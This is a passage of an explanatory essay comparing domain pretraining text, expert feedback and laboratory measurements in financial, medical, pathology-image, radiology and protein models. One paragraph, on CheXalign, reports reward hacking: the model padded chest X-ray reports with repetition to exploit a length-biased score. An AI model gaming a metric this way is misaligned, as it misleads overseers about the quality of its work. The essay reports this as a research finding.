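The comparison is a little rough, because Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and their headline data had six labels where Bloomberg's had nine. The four-point gap on headlines therefore means little. But the much larger gaps, 35 points on news sentiment and 33 points on earnings reports, are hard to reconcile with the idea that a financial model needs a financial archive.

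BloombergGPT still beat GPT-4 at finding names, but so did GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, so training on financial text probably doesn't explain the result. Both OpenAI models seem to have been weak at this kind of labelling. Li's team suspects that RLHF helps models answer questions but does little to help them label names and relations.

GPT-4 had both more general training than BloombergGPT and human feedback, so we can't tell from its wins which of the two mattered. ChatGPT also had human feedback, but it did worse than BloombergGPT on headlines and names, and only slightly better on sentiment about a particular target. Feedback alone was evidently not enough to beat the financial model on every task. This is only a small clue to what mattered for GPT-4, because OpenAI changed many things between ChatGPT and GPT-4 and has published little about either.

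The small fine-tuned models did best on headlines, names and relations. The best model on names was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models. It was trained on a handful of financial agreements, fewer than 55,000 words in total, in which people had marked every name. The same method scored only 17 when its labelled examples came from general text. For a narrow task with fixed labels, a few labelled documents of the right kind therefore helped more than hundreds of billions of tokens of unlabelled text. But those documents were useful only for that task, whereas GPT-4 could attempt all six tasks.

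GPT-4 answered 76% of the questions about earnings reports correctly, still below the 89% for financial experts but above the 47% for members of the general public.

### Ten medical models and their base models

To isolate the effect of a field's text, researchers need to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) came close to this in medicine. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, they compared each of ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the base model its developers had started from.

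Some test questions resembled medical exams, and others were about clinicians' notes on real patients. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and grammatical slips and look very different from the journal articles that most of the medical models were trained on. The team tested the models as they were and again after supervised fine-tuning on each test's own training questions. The table shows how often the medical model was significantly better than its base model, about the same, or significantly worse.

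| Questions | Condition | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style | No examples in the prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam-style | Three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Exam-style | After fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples in the prompt | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
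| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The most striking result, that the medical models lost 56.7% of comparisons on clinical notes, comes from only three sets of questions, all built on short snippets. The team could not use more because most full-length notes did not fit in a prompt alongside three worked examples. In one set, models judge whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, and in the other two they identify what an ambiguous abbreviation stands for. Ten models and three sets make 30 comparisons, of which the medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. These results cast doubt on a general benefit from medical text, but they are weak evidence about other tasks, such as summarising a patient's history.

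Without examples in the prompt, the team could use all eight sets of clinical questions, and the medical models did somewhat better. Two of them, Clinical Camel and the first version of Med42, account for 13 of the 21 wins. Their training material included conversations or questions with answers, not just medical prose. Their shared base model, Llama-2-70B, had no instruction training and often struggled to give a usable answer without examples, so the two models may have won largely because they had been trained to answer questions.

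The same problem inflated the losses. Jeong and colleagues normally counted an answer as wrong if it did not clearly match one of the options. When every model had to pick an option, the share of comparisons that the medical models lost, when given three examples, fell from 38.2% to 14.6% on exam questions and from 56.7% to 43.3% on clinical notes. Much of the apparent damage on exam questions was therefore a failure to answer in the expected form rather than a loss of medical knowledge. Forcing a choice did not turn the losses into wins, though, and nearly three quarters of the comparisons on exam questions became ties.

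The medical models got their best result after fine-tuning, when they won over half of the exam comparisons and lost none. But the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points, and on clinical notes, fine-tuned medical and general models were almost always indistinguishable.

### How the prompt can decide the winner

Most of the ten models came with papers or announcements reporting good results. Jeong's team found that the developers of three of the seven model families had not compared their model with its base model. A medical model that beats a different, older general model may just have started from a better base. None of the seven had been tested by their developers for whether the differences were statistically significant.

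A shared prompt can favour some models over others, because language models are sensitive to details that no human reader would care about, and the details that suit one model rarely suit another. The team therefore generated ten prompt formats at random, added a standard one, and combined each with ten different sets of worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on practice questions and gave each model the one that worked best for it.

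On one set of exam questions, the best prompt format for Clinical Camel put asterisks around the word "Question", while the best format for its base model put three hash signs in front of it. Across the exam tests, when each model had its own prompt, Clinical Camel won none of its comparisons with the base model and lost 36.4%. When both models received the prompt that suited Clinical Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. A developer who spends weeks working with a new medical model and then tests the base model with the same prompt could easily produce this kind of result without meaning to.

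Chance can also affect the results, because some of the tests are small. The medical genetics test has 100 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. To allow for this, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of questions from each test, with replacement, and recalculated the difference between the two models' scores each time. They declared a winner only if the middle 95% of these differences lay entirely on one side of zero.

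Dropping both precautions raised the medical models' win rate from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam questions given without examples, and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes. Part of the increase comes from the absence of ties, since even two equally good models would then each win about half the time. But 74.2% is well above half, and readers of the earlier papers would have taken it as strong evidence that training on medical text helps.

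### What the base model has already read

The most likely reason so much medical text helped so little is that the base models had already been trained on it. Nearly all of the medical models relied on PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and PubMed articles are a standard part of general training collections. Even Bloomberg's collection for its financial model contained about 24 billion tokens from PubMed.

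That is roughly 80 times as much medical text as in *Hippocrates* (Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues, 2024), which continued the pretraining of two 7-billion-parameter models on 298 million tokens of clinical guidelines, patient summaries and research abstracts. About two thirds of those tokens came from PubMed. The average score on six medical exams rose from 34.0% to 34.4% for Llama 2 and from 39.3% to 41.0% for Mistral. This is a weak test of what medical text can do, because there was so little of it and the training updated only a small set of added parameters. It does show that a modest collection adds little when the base model has probably seen most of it.

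Training on medical text helped more where the base models had been trained on less of it. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, worked in German, where good medical text is scarcer. They had a language model label about 260,000 German web documents as medical or not, trained a small classifier on the labels, and used it to pick 7.3 million medical documents from a collection of 428 million. They then continued pretraining three general models on the selected documents.

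| Base model | Average score before | After medical text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 56.3% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 59.1% | 64.9% | 5.8 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 71.9% | 73.5% | 1.6 |

The two smaller models gained substantially from text that anyone can download. The larger model, which contained far more knowledge to begin with, gained about as much as the standard error of its score.

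Training on medical text raised Qwen2.5's average score from 59.1% to 64.9%, but part of that gain came from more training on German text. In a control run, the team trained the model on the same number of tokens of randomly chosen German web text, in which less than 1% of documents were medical. Its average score rose to 61.7%, nearly half of the gain from medical text, and it did slightly better than the medical version on one of the four tests. Without this control, a developer would have credited the whole gain to medical text. Few other studies of continued pretraining include a similar control, though they should.

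The base model may also have lacked the relevant text in *PediatricsGPT* (2024), which describes a Chinese assistant for children's medicine. Its developers extracted text from printed textbooks and collected more than 500 treatment guidelines. When they left out continued pretraining, doctors preferred the model's answers noticeably less often, as the last part of this section describes.

### Adding the text early or late

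All of these medical models began as finished general models and were then trained on medical text, whereas Bloomberg included its financial text from the start of training. Some experiments from 2026 suggest that the timing itself makes a difference.

The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, they replaced between 0.1% and 5% of this text with text from a specialised collection of about 300 million tokens, covering chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs. At 5%, pretraining repeated the collection about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection for as long as its loss on unseen specialised text kept falling. Since all the models could learn from the specialised text during fine-tuning, the experiment tested only whether training on it earlier helped.

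Early exposure helped in all three fields. After fine-tuning, it lowered the best models' loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. For comparison, ten times more text would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 2%, as calculated earlier. On music, the model with early exposure reached the ordinary model's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion that had been trained on the specialised text only in fine-tuning. The models with early exposure also scored up to 6 percentage points higher on multiple-choice mathematics questions and lost less of their general knowledge.

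The general text probably explains why so much repetition did no harm. A model fine-tuned only on a small specialised collection soon begins to memorise it, but in pretraining the unrelated material around each specialised passage makes memorising less likely. Mixing some general text back in during fine-tuning slowed the memorising but did not make up for introducing the specialised text only after pretraining.

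Repetition does have a limit. The researchers described the loss on unseen specialised text as the sum of two parts:

test loss = (A/T^a + C) + B T^b

T is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other letters are positive constants that depend in part on the share of specialised text. The part in brackets is the loss on the specialised training text, which keeps falling. The last term is the gap between training text and unseen text, which keeps growing as the model memorises. Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives the point at which further training starts to do harm:

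T* = (aA/(bB))^(1/(a + b))

A larger share of specialised text makes the gap grow faster, so the turning point comes sooner. With 10% music notation, the loss started to rise after roughly 50 to 70 billion tokens. A 10% share was still best for runs of up to about 30 billion tokens, but 2% was better for runs of more than 240 billion. Very small collections work better when they are added later in training. With only 30 million tokens of music, the better approach was to train on general text for 180 billion tokens and mix in the music during the last 20 billion.

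Mixing in specialised text early also helped most when the general text contained little similar material. In a separate experiment on translation from English to Japanese, the researchers varied how much ordinary Japanese text the models read during pretraining. The benefit of adding translated sentences early rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese fell from 10% to 0.1%. In the main experiment, chemistry had gained least, and the web has plenty of text about it. The web probably covers English-language medicine more like chemistry than like music notation, but the researchers didn't test this.

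Early mixing is difficult for most companies because it means they can't start from a finished general model. A few can persuade the developer of a leading model to add their text, as the legal software company Harvey did with GPT-4. Others would have to pretrain their own model. The researchers estimate that a small model of this kind becomes cheaper than a fine-tuned model three times its size after processing about a trillion tokens, because it costs less to run. This assumes that the company keeps using the same model for that long. BloombergGPT was trained with early mixing and had enough financial text that none had to be repeated, but a general model overtook it on most public tests within the year.

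### Exam scores and useful answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from measurements of loss or from questions with a fixed answer. These test a model's knowledge, but not how useful a doctor would find its advice. Training on more text can increase a model's knowledge and still make its answers less useful.

Doll's German models had this problem. Continued pretraining on web documents made them worse at following instructions, so the team merged each medical model with its original version by blending their parameters. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared the models' answers to medical questions. The merged Qwen2.5 beat its original version 66% of the time. It also won 31% of comparisons with the general 24-billion-parameter model, up from 9%. The merged 24-billion-parameter model had the highest exam score, 74.9%, which was three points above its original version, but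 GPT-4.1-mini preferred the original's answers.

The merged models with 7 billion parameters contradicted themselves less and left out less, but became wordier. The merged Mistral switched to another language in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before merging. A German doctor would find such an assistant close to useless, whatever its exam score. Doll and colleagues suspect that the merging method suits large models poorly, so medical text may not be the only cause of the 24-billion-parameter model's result. No doctors judged the answers.

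Exam scores can also fail to show the value of feedback. After continued pretraining, Acikgoz and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning on exam questions and then training on preferences. Fine-tuning produced almost all the improvement, raising Llama 2 from 34.4% to 53.0% and Mistral from 41.0% to 61.1%. A large gain was to be expected, because the fine-tuning questions came from the training set of one of the exams. Preference training lowered the scores slightly, to 52.5% and 59.6%. However, the preferences concerned answers to patients' questions, and a model could become much better at answering those without scoring higher on a multiple-choice exam.

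GPT-4 supplied the preferences in place of doctors, at a cost of $120. On a sample of 250 cases, it agreed with one doctor 69% of the time and with another 84%, while the two doctors agreed with each other 71% of the time. GPT-4 therefore matched each doctor's choices about as well as the other doctor did, at least when choosing between ready-made answers.

*PediatricsGPT* is more informative about usefulness because three doctors judged the answers by majority vote. They compared several versions of the model with ChatGPT on professionalism, factual accuracy and safety. GPT-4 made the same comparisons using its own criteria. The table shows the average win rate over five sets of 300 questions each.

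| Version of the model | Win rate according to doctors | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| Without continued pretraining | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Without the first round of fine-tuning | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| Without the second round of fine-tuning | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Without preference training | 41.8% | 54.4% |

Leaving out continued pretraining lowered the scores doctors gave the model by 5 to 7 percentage points on each of the five sets, more than leaving out any other stage. This is the best evidence in either field that text can make a specialised model more useful. The measured effect of fine-tuning is probably too low, because removing one round left the other in place. The pretraining material also contained some questions with answers, but these explain only a small part of pretraining's effect, since removing them lowered the average score by 1.8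 points.

Preference training added 2 to 4 points on each set according to the doctors, but only 1 or 2 according to GPT-4. A team that relied on GPT-4 alone might have dropped the stage as a waste of effort. A gain of 2 to 4 points on a single set of 300 questions could be chance, but the doctors favoured the complete model on all five sets.

The model never received expert feedback on its answers, so these results don't show that text is worth more than twice as much as such feedback. For the preferred answers, the developers rephrased existing ones in a warmer style. For the rejected answers, they used the output of a weaker medical assistant. The model therefore learned to sound considerate and to avoid a weaker system's mistakes, but no doctor pointed out the model's own mistakes. In later work at OpenAI, physicians did set out what a good health answer should contain.

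## A pathologist correcting synthetic bone marrow images

*Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that generated pictures of bone marrow cells. A pathologist marked the ones that were biologically wrong, and, unlike PediatricsGPT, the model was trained on these expert verdicts about its own output.

Privacy rules make real bone marrow images hard to share, and some diseases are too rare to provide many. Researchers hope to train diagnostic software on synthetic images instead, which only works if the cells are accurate. The early images in this study looked like real microscope pictures, but the pathologist found eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) without the two-lobed nucleus they should have, and red blood cells that weren't red enough.

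### How the generator learned from the labels

The generator was a diffusion model. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to a real image until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse these steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided here by the name of a cell type. Sun's team trained it on 128 real images of each of 16 cell types, or 2,048 in total. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels.

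The model then generated 3,936 images, which the pathologist checked against seven criteria: the size of the cell, the shape and size of its nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to surrounding cytoplasm, the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the pattern of the chromatin (the DNA and protein inside the nucleus), inclusions, and granules. An image that failed any criterion was judged implausible. To save time, the pathologist recorded only this verdict and not which criterion had failed. Of all the images, 1,484 (38%) passed, but the pass rate was only 14% for images of basophils, another type of white blood cell.

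In the second step, the team trained a reward model to predict the verdict from an image and its intended cell type. They also trained it on the real images, each paired with a random cell type, and labelled a pair implausible if the type was wrong. This took no extra expert time because the team already knew the right types.

The third step was reward-weighted fine-tuning, which lowers

loss = average over generated images of [−w(x, c) ln p(x|c)] + β × average over real images of [−ln p(x|c)]

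Here x is an image, c is its cell type, p(x|c) is the probability that the generator gives the image, and β sets how much the real images count. The weight w is the predicted probability that the pathologist would find the image plausible. The paper codes implausible images as 1, so its reward model predicts implausibility, but its printed formula uses that prediction directly as the weight. This would train the generator to make more of the implausible images. The weight should be one minus the prediction.

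If we leave out the real images and assume that all the generated images come from the original model, p0, training raises the sum of p0(x) w(x) ln p(x) over all images. If Z is the sum of p0(x) w(x), then the values q(x) = p0(x) w(x)/Z are probabilities, and the sum being raised equals Z Σ q(x) ln p(x). This is highest when p = q, for the same reason that the best predictor of the sore-knee texts reproduced their 70/30 split. The weighting therefore makes an image's new probability proportional to its old one times w(x).

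Suppose 21% of a model's images are plausible, and the reward model gives each plausible image a weight of 0.9 and every other image 0.1. Weighting raises the plausible share to 0.189/(0.189 + 0.079), or 71%. With a less confident reward model that gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the share rises only to 29%. As with the rewards for language models, the first term cannot reinforce an image that the generator never produces, so the generator can learn to make such images only from the real ones.

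### From 21% to 75% plausible

A pathologist then judged 400 new images from the original generator and 400 from the fine-tuned one, 25 per cell type from each. The pathologist found 21% of the images plausible before feedback and 75% after. The share rose for every cell type, from 16% to 100% for basophils but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes. The four types that started at 12% or lower reached 61% on average, compared with 80% for the other twelve. This fits the idea that feedback works best where the model is already right fairly often, although 25 images per type is a small sample.

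The 21% is hard to reconcile with the first round, in which 38% of the original generator's images passed. With 400 images the standard error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Perhaps the pathologist had become stricter, or a different one did the second evaluation. The comparison with 75% should still hold, because one expert judged both sets of 400. However, the paper doesn't mention hiding from the expert which set each image came from.

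A second test is more convincing because it didn't depend on that expert's opinion of the generated images. Sun and colleagues trained a separate program to recognise the 16 cell types on 128 images per type, from one source at a time, and tested it on 512 real images held out of training.

| Images used to train the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Generated, no feedback | 60.33 |
| Generated, automatic feedback | 63.47 |
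| Generated, pathologist's labels only | 71.80 |
| Generated, pathologist's labels and real images with shuffled cell types | 75.80 |
| Real | 79.03 |

The full method closed 83% of the gap between the original generated images and real ones. About a quarter of that gain came from adding real images with shuffled cell types to the reward model's training set, so the pathologist's labels account for most, but not all, of the improvement.

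The automatic feedback came from a classifier that checked whether an image looked like the intended cell type. It closed only 17% of the gap, and with 512 test images a three-point difference could be chance. It also made the images less varied. The share of real images that resembled something the generator could produce fell from 52% to 44%, whereas the pathologist's feedback raised it to 57%, even though variety wasn't one of the criteria. But the classifier was a weak alternative to an expert, because it had learned from the same 2,048 images as the generator and couldn't flag a cell of the right type with the wrong granules.

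The team repeated the classifier test with 10%, 50% and 100% of the pathologist's labels. The scores rose with each increase, but 10%, or about 394 labels, already made a large difference. Further labels seem to have brought diminishing returns, as with comparisons of text.

In a final experiment, the pathologist taught the generator to distinguish two kinds of mature neutrophil, a common white blood cell, that the original labels had grouped together. "Band" neutrophils have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, while "segmented" ones have a nucleus with several lobes. The difference matters because a high share of band cells can indicate acute infection. The pathologist labelled the two kinds, and the team trained a classifier on these labels and added its predictions to the fine-tuning loss. The generator could then produce either kind on request. Accuracy on the new subtypes was 72%, compared with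 50% for guessing.

More images labelled only "neutrophil" would not have taught the model which cells doctors call band cells. But the pathologist could instead have sorted the real neutrophil images into band cells and other neutrophils, and a model trained on those labels might have learned the same distinction. The experiment shows that an expert has to supply the distinction, but not necessarily by judging the model's output.

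### Would more real images have worked as well?

Sun's team never trained the generator on more real images, so their results can't show that feedback was necessary. They expect that a large enough set of medical images would contain the clinical knowledge. They argue for feedback because labelled sets usually contain only a few thousand images, and a model trained on that few learns what makes a picture look realistic but misses the finer biology.

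The feedback should be compared with what else a pathologist could have done in the same time. The 3,936 judgements are almost twice as many as there were training images. If pathologists had identified the same number of real cells instead, the training set would have grown from 128 to 374 images per type. This might have taken more work per image, since the dataset's cell types came from a consensus of specialists, while the feedback was a quick yes or no. Nobody knows whether the extra images or the feedback would have produced the better generator.

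Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024) come closest to filling this gap in *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*. They trained a diffusion model called CytoDiffusion on 32,619 real images of blood cells, about 16 times as many as Sun's team had, with no feedback on its output. Ten haematologists then tried to tell real cells from generated ones in 288 images each. They were right 52.3% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. When they named the type of a generated cell, their answer matched the intended type 98.6% of the time.

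Nobody checked these cells against Sun's seven criteria, but a haematologist looking for fakes would surely have noticed a nucleus of the wrong shape. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce biologically accurate cells with enough images. The comparison with Sun isn't controlled, since the two teams used different models and different cells, and bone marrow contains many immature stages that even specialists find hard to tell apart. According to Sun's appendix, however, the team had tried a latent diffusion model, the same general kind as CytoDiffusion, and most of its cells did not match the intended type. The approach may simply have needed more than 2,048 images.

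Later work on tissue images supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. In *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025), a pathologist also did little better than chance at spotting generated samples, but one of the three test sets had only 40 images. Guan, Fan and colleagues used about 2.8 million captioned images in *A Semantically Enhanced Generative Foundation Model Improves Pathological Image Synthesis* (2025). Three pathologists scored how well generated images matched a description, and the new model averaged 3.27 out of 4, against 2.46 for the best competitor. The average scores of the four models add up to 10, as they would if the pathologists had ranked them from 1 to 4. The new model was therefore usually the best of the four, but the scores don't show how often its images were correct.

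Improving the generator can also matter more than either data or feedback. In *AI Diffusion Models Generate Realistic Synthetic Dental Radiographs Using a Limited Dataset*, Kirkwood, Choi and colleagues (2025) had a dentist select 225 suitable X-rays from 10,000. According to the review *Current evidence of generative artificial intelligence*, a dentist found fewer than 15% of the first model's images realistic. Training on 57 carefully chosen X-rays and duplicates of them raised this to 22%, and refining the model as well raised it to 90%. Expert feedback on the first model would have looked very valuable, even though most of the problem lay in the model's design.

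### A checklist in place of the pathologist

An expert can also write criteria for a model to apply. In *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dermatologist designed checklists for 20 skin conditions, covering the location, type, shape and size, colour and texture of the marks on the skin. GPT-4o applied the checklists to pairs of generated images, and the image that met more criteria was labelled as preferred. The team trained the generator on 1,024 such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred images more likely without a separate reward model.

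Medical experts then checked 200 images from each version. After training, 55.5% met at least three of the five criteria, up from 18.5%. This test was less strict than Sun's, in which a single fault failed an image, but the feedback clearly improved the images without an expert looking at each pair. Reward-weighted fine-tuning on the same feedback reached only 38.9%, so Sun's method may not have made full use of the pathologist's labels.

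The content of the checklist made a big difference. A small skin-disease classifier trained only on real photographs was right 29.3% of the time. Adding images from a generator trained with one-sentence descriptions raised this to 32.8%, and using the detailed checklists instead raised it to 38.3%. GPT-4o did the checking in both cases, so the extra 5.5 points came from what the expert had written down.

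Wang and colleagues also varied the number of real photographs. With their stronger classifier, the results form a small version of the grid that a fair test needs:

| Images added to the real photographs | 310 real photographs | 3,100 real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 49.9% |
| Generated, no feedback | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| Generated, with checklist feedback | 37.4% | 55.0% |

Using ten times as many real photographs added 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the row of the table. Feedback on the generated images added 7 points with the smaller set of real photographs and 4 with the larger. More data therefore helped much more than feedback, but it didn't make feedback redundant. The study doesn't give the cost of 2,790 more labelled photographs or of a dermatologist's checklists, so we can't tell from the table which is better value for money.

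A year later, a team that shared one member with Wang's removed the expert from training altogether. *CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write the criteria and a medical model that compares images with text to score the generated pictures. Two physicians ranked chest X-rays made by several methods in 100 cases, without knowing which method had made each one, and put CRAFT first in 67%. Automatic feedback did much better here than in Sun's experiment, probably because the scoring model had learned medicine from far more than 2,048 images. In a sense, more data did replace the expert, because it improved the scoring model.

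However, an X-ray that ranks first can still be wrong. By the team's automatic score, 61% of CRAFT's chest X-rays fell below the 25th percentile of real ones, compared with 69% for the best competing method. Adding CRAFT's images to a chest X-ray classifier's training set gave an accuracy of 57.0%, barely above the 56.6% for the strongest competitor. Chung and colleagues warn that their score can't replace expert review, and they didn't train a version on physicians' judgements for comparison. Other researchers still prefer to ask experts directly. *PrefPaint* (2025), for instance, trains a generator of polyp images on specialists' yes-or-no verdicts.

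### Radiology reports that already exist

Radiologists' time is a serious obstacle for this kind of training. The review *Decoding large language models for radiology* attributes the slow adoption of RLHF in radiology to the amount of feedback it needs. But radiologists routinely write reports on X-rays, and hospitals have released large collections of them, so an AI-written report can often be compared with a correct version, which doesn't exist for a generated bone marrow cell.

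*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned these reference reports into feedback. A model wrote four reports for each chest X-ray, software scored each one against the radiologist's report, and the best and worst became a training pair. Training on these pairs raised the average score for agreement with radiologists' reports on 14 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from 47.9 to as much as 54.6. A newer model improved much less, from 55.1 to at most 56.4.

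The experiment also produced reward hacking. Longer reports tended to score higher on one of the automatic measures, which was based on a language model. When the team used that measure both to choose the training pairs and to select the best version of the model, the average report grew from 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. Correcting the score for length when selecting the model cut the average to 69 words. A radiologist would have spotted the padding immediately, but only one took part and reviewed just three cases. Hein and colleagues consider their study incomplete until more radiologists have evaluated the reports.

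In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), a radiologist with 15 years of experience compared 100 pairs of reports from a model before and after preference training. The radiologist preferred the new report in 33 cases and the old one in 7, and rated the other 60 as ties. This is an improvement, but in most cases the training made no difference that mattered to this radiologist.

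Automatic scores are also getting closer to radiologists' opinions. To test one such score, *CRIMSON* (2026) collected ratings from three chest radiologists, who all judged two candidate reports for each of 100 cases. The score's rankings matched the radiologists' almost as closely as the radiologists' rankings matched one another. But some of the candidates were reports picked at random or reports with findings added or removed, which are easier to rank than two competent reports. The radiologists also had a reference report to judge against in every case, and a model reading a new patient's X-ray would not have one.

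## Protein models: more sequences against laboratory measurements

A laboratory can test a designed protein without relying on anyone's opinion, by making it and measuring how brightly it glows, how much heat it survives or how tightly it binds to another molecule. Public databases hold hundreds of millions of natural protein sequences. Researchers can therefore vary both the amount of raw data and the number of measurements, and one study of protein models comes close to covering the combinations that a fair test needs.

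### How a protein model scores a mutation

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, without labels for what the proteins do, by predicting the next amino acid or filling in hidden ones.

To score a protein x, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its amino acids:

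score(x) = Σ ln p(x_i)

Here p(x_i) is the probability of the amino acid at position i. Suppose the model gives the natural amino acid at one position a probability of 40% and a proposed replacement 2%. If nothing else changes, the mutation lowers the score by ln(0.40/0.02), or 3.0, which researchers read as a prediction that the mutation will be harmful.

The method works because organisms with badly damaged proteins tend to die out, so their sequences rarely reach a database. But designers often want properties that natural selection did not favour. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz, 2025) gives the example of extreme heat resistance in an organism that lives at moderate temperatures. A model trained on natural proteins gives such a design almost no probability. Evolution cannot reach some other useful proteins because every path to them leads through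 versions that work worse. The databases are also biased, since biologists have sequenced some branches of life far more than others.

Training on more natural sequences gives a model a better estimate of what evolution kept, just as more texts about sore knees gave a better estimate of the 70/30 split, but it doesn't bring that estimate closer to the designer's goal.

### Fourteen yearly snapshots

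*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) measures how much the extra sequences help. It uses 14 AMPLIFY models, each with 120 million parameters, which another team had trained in the same way on yearly snapshots of the protein database UniRef100. The database grew from 11.7 million sequences in 2011 to 391 million in 2024.

Spinner and colleagues used 213 datasets from ProteinGym, a public collection of experiments in which laboratories made many mutants of a protein and measured each one. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the model's scores and the measurements, which is 1 if both put the mutants in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

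They then added measurements. They trained ridge regression, a simple statistical method, on a random part of the measurements and used it to predict the rest from the model's internal representation of each mutant.

| Measurements used for training | Average rank correlation | Better of two mutants identified |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of the 14 models) | 0.38 | 63% |
| 10% of each dataset | 0.52 | 68% |
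| 80% of each dataset | about 0.675 | 74% |

The last column is a rough translation. If predictions and measurements jointly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of ρ means that the prediction picks the better of two random mutants with probability

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6))

Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so sequences alone added about 13 percentage points, and measuring a tenth of the mutants added another 5. Measuring a tenth can still be a lot of work, since a dataset of 15,000 mutants would require 1,500 measurements.

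Performance fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database nearly doubled from 134 million to 262 million sequences. (Spinner and colleagues write that a billion sequences were added, but their table shows an increase of 128 million.) Many of the new sequences resembled existing ones. UniRef50, a version of the database that groups proteins sharing at least half their sequence, gained only 19 million groups over the same period.

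This is weaker evidence against adding data than it looks. Each snapshot has only one trained model, so a small dip could come from an unlucky training run. The snapshots also differ in content as well as size, because the database's curators remove entries and biologists sequence different organisms from year to year. Isolating the effect of quantity would require training on random samples of different sizes from a single snapshot, several times each. The models are also small, at 120 million parameters, and a larger one might have made better use of 391 million sequences.

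OpenAI reported more regular gains in 2025 from GPT-4b micro, a protein research model it developed with Retro Biosciences. As the models and their protein datasets grew, sequence prediction and benchmark scores improved predictably. But OpenAI warned that such computer-based tests are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores make a model more useful in practice.

Spinner's team found no sign that adding more sequences had stopped helping, but the benefit seemed to depend on the type of measurement. Predictions improved steadily with later snapshots on the 73 datasets that measured how well a whole organism survived or grew. They fluctuated on stability, activity, expression (how much of the protein a cell produces) and binding, though binding had only 13 datasets. This pattern would be expected if sequences mainly record what helped organisms survive. Predictions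 also generally improved for proteins with many known relatives in the databases, and generally got worse for the 35 datasets on proteins with few.

### Measurements at positions nobody had tested

Random splits overstate how well models that use measurements perform. If the training set contains one mutation at position 50 and the test set contains another, the regression can learn that mutations there tend to be harmful and score well without learning about the rest of the protein.

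To show the size of this leak, Spinner and colleagues ran the regression without a language model, using only a code for the amino acid at each position. On random splits, this crude method beat the language models' representations until a large share of the measurements was available for training. The researchers then cut each protein into five consecutive segments, trained on mutations in some, and tested on the others. The crude method's correlation dropped to nearly zero because its training data contained no mutations at the tested positions. The scores of 0.52 and 0.675 therefore overstate how much measurements help with untested parts of a protein.

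With the language models' representations, however, predictions for untested segments worked, and they improved as more segments were measured. Pretraining on sequences thus makes measurements of some segments useful for predicting others. The amount of pretraining mattered surprisingly little, since for a given number of measured segments, the later snapshots had no consistent advantage over the earlier ones. A developer working on such a protein would need a pretrained model, but could probably gain more from another round of experiments than from another few years of sequences.

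### One experiment against a decade of sequencing

The case for data is much stronger for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Biologists know it well and have sequenced many versions of it. ProteinGym includes four large experiments on its mutations, from 2012 to 2015.

Without any laboratory measurements, the models' rank correlation rose from about 0.25 for the early snapshots to above 0.6 for the later ones. By the conversion above, that raises the chance of picking the better of two mutants from 58% to 71%.

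A regression trained on the 2012 experiment alone predicted the later experiments with a correlation of around 0.6, whichever of the 14 language models supplied the representations. Models that used sequences alone reached that level only around 2020, when the database held 216 million entries. One experiment improved predictions about as much as nine years of database growth. Regressions trained on two or three experiments beat every model that used sequences alone.

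The comparison favours the measurements, though, because all four experiments covered nearly the same mutations. The regression was trained on the 2012 results, so it mostly had to predict what another experiment would find for mutants it had already seen. The models that used only sequences had no measurements to learn from and still matched the first experiment. For a well-studied protein with many relatives, raw sequence data can evidently replace some laboratory work.

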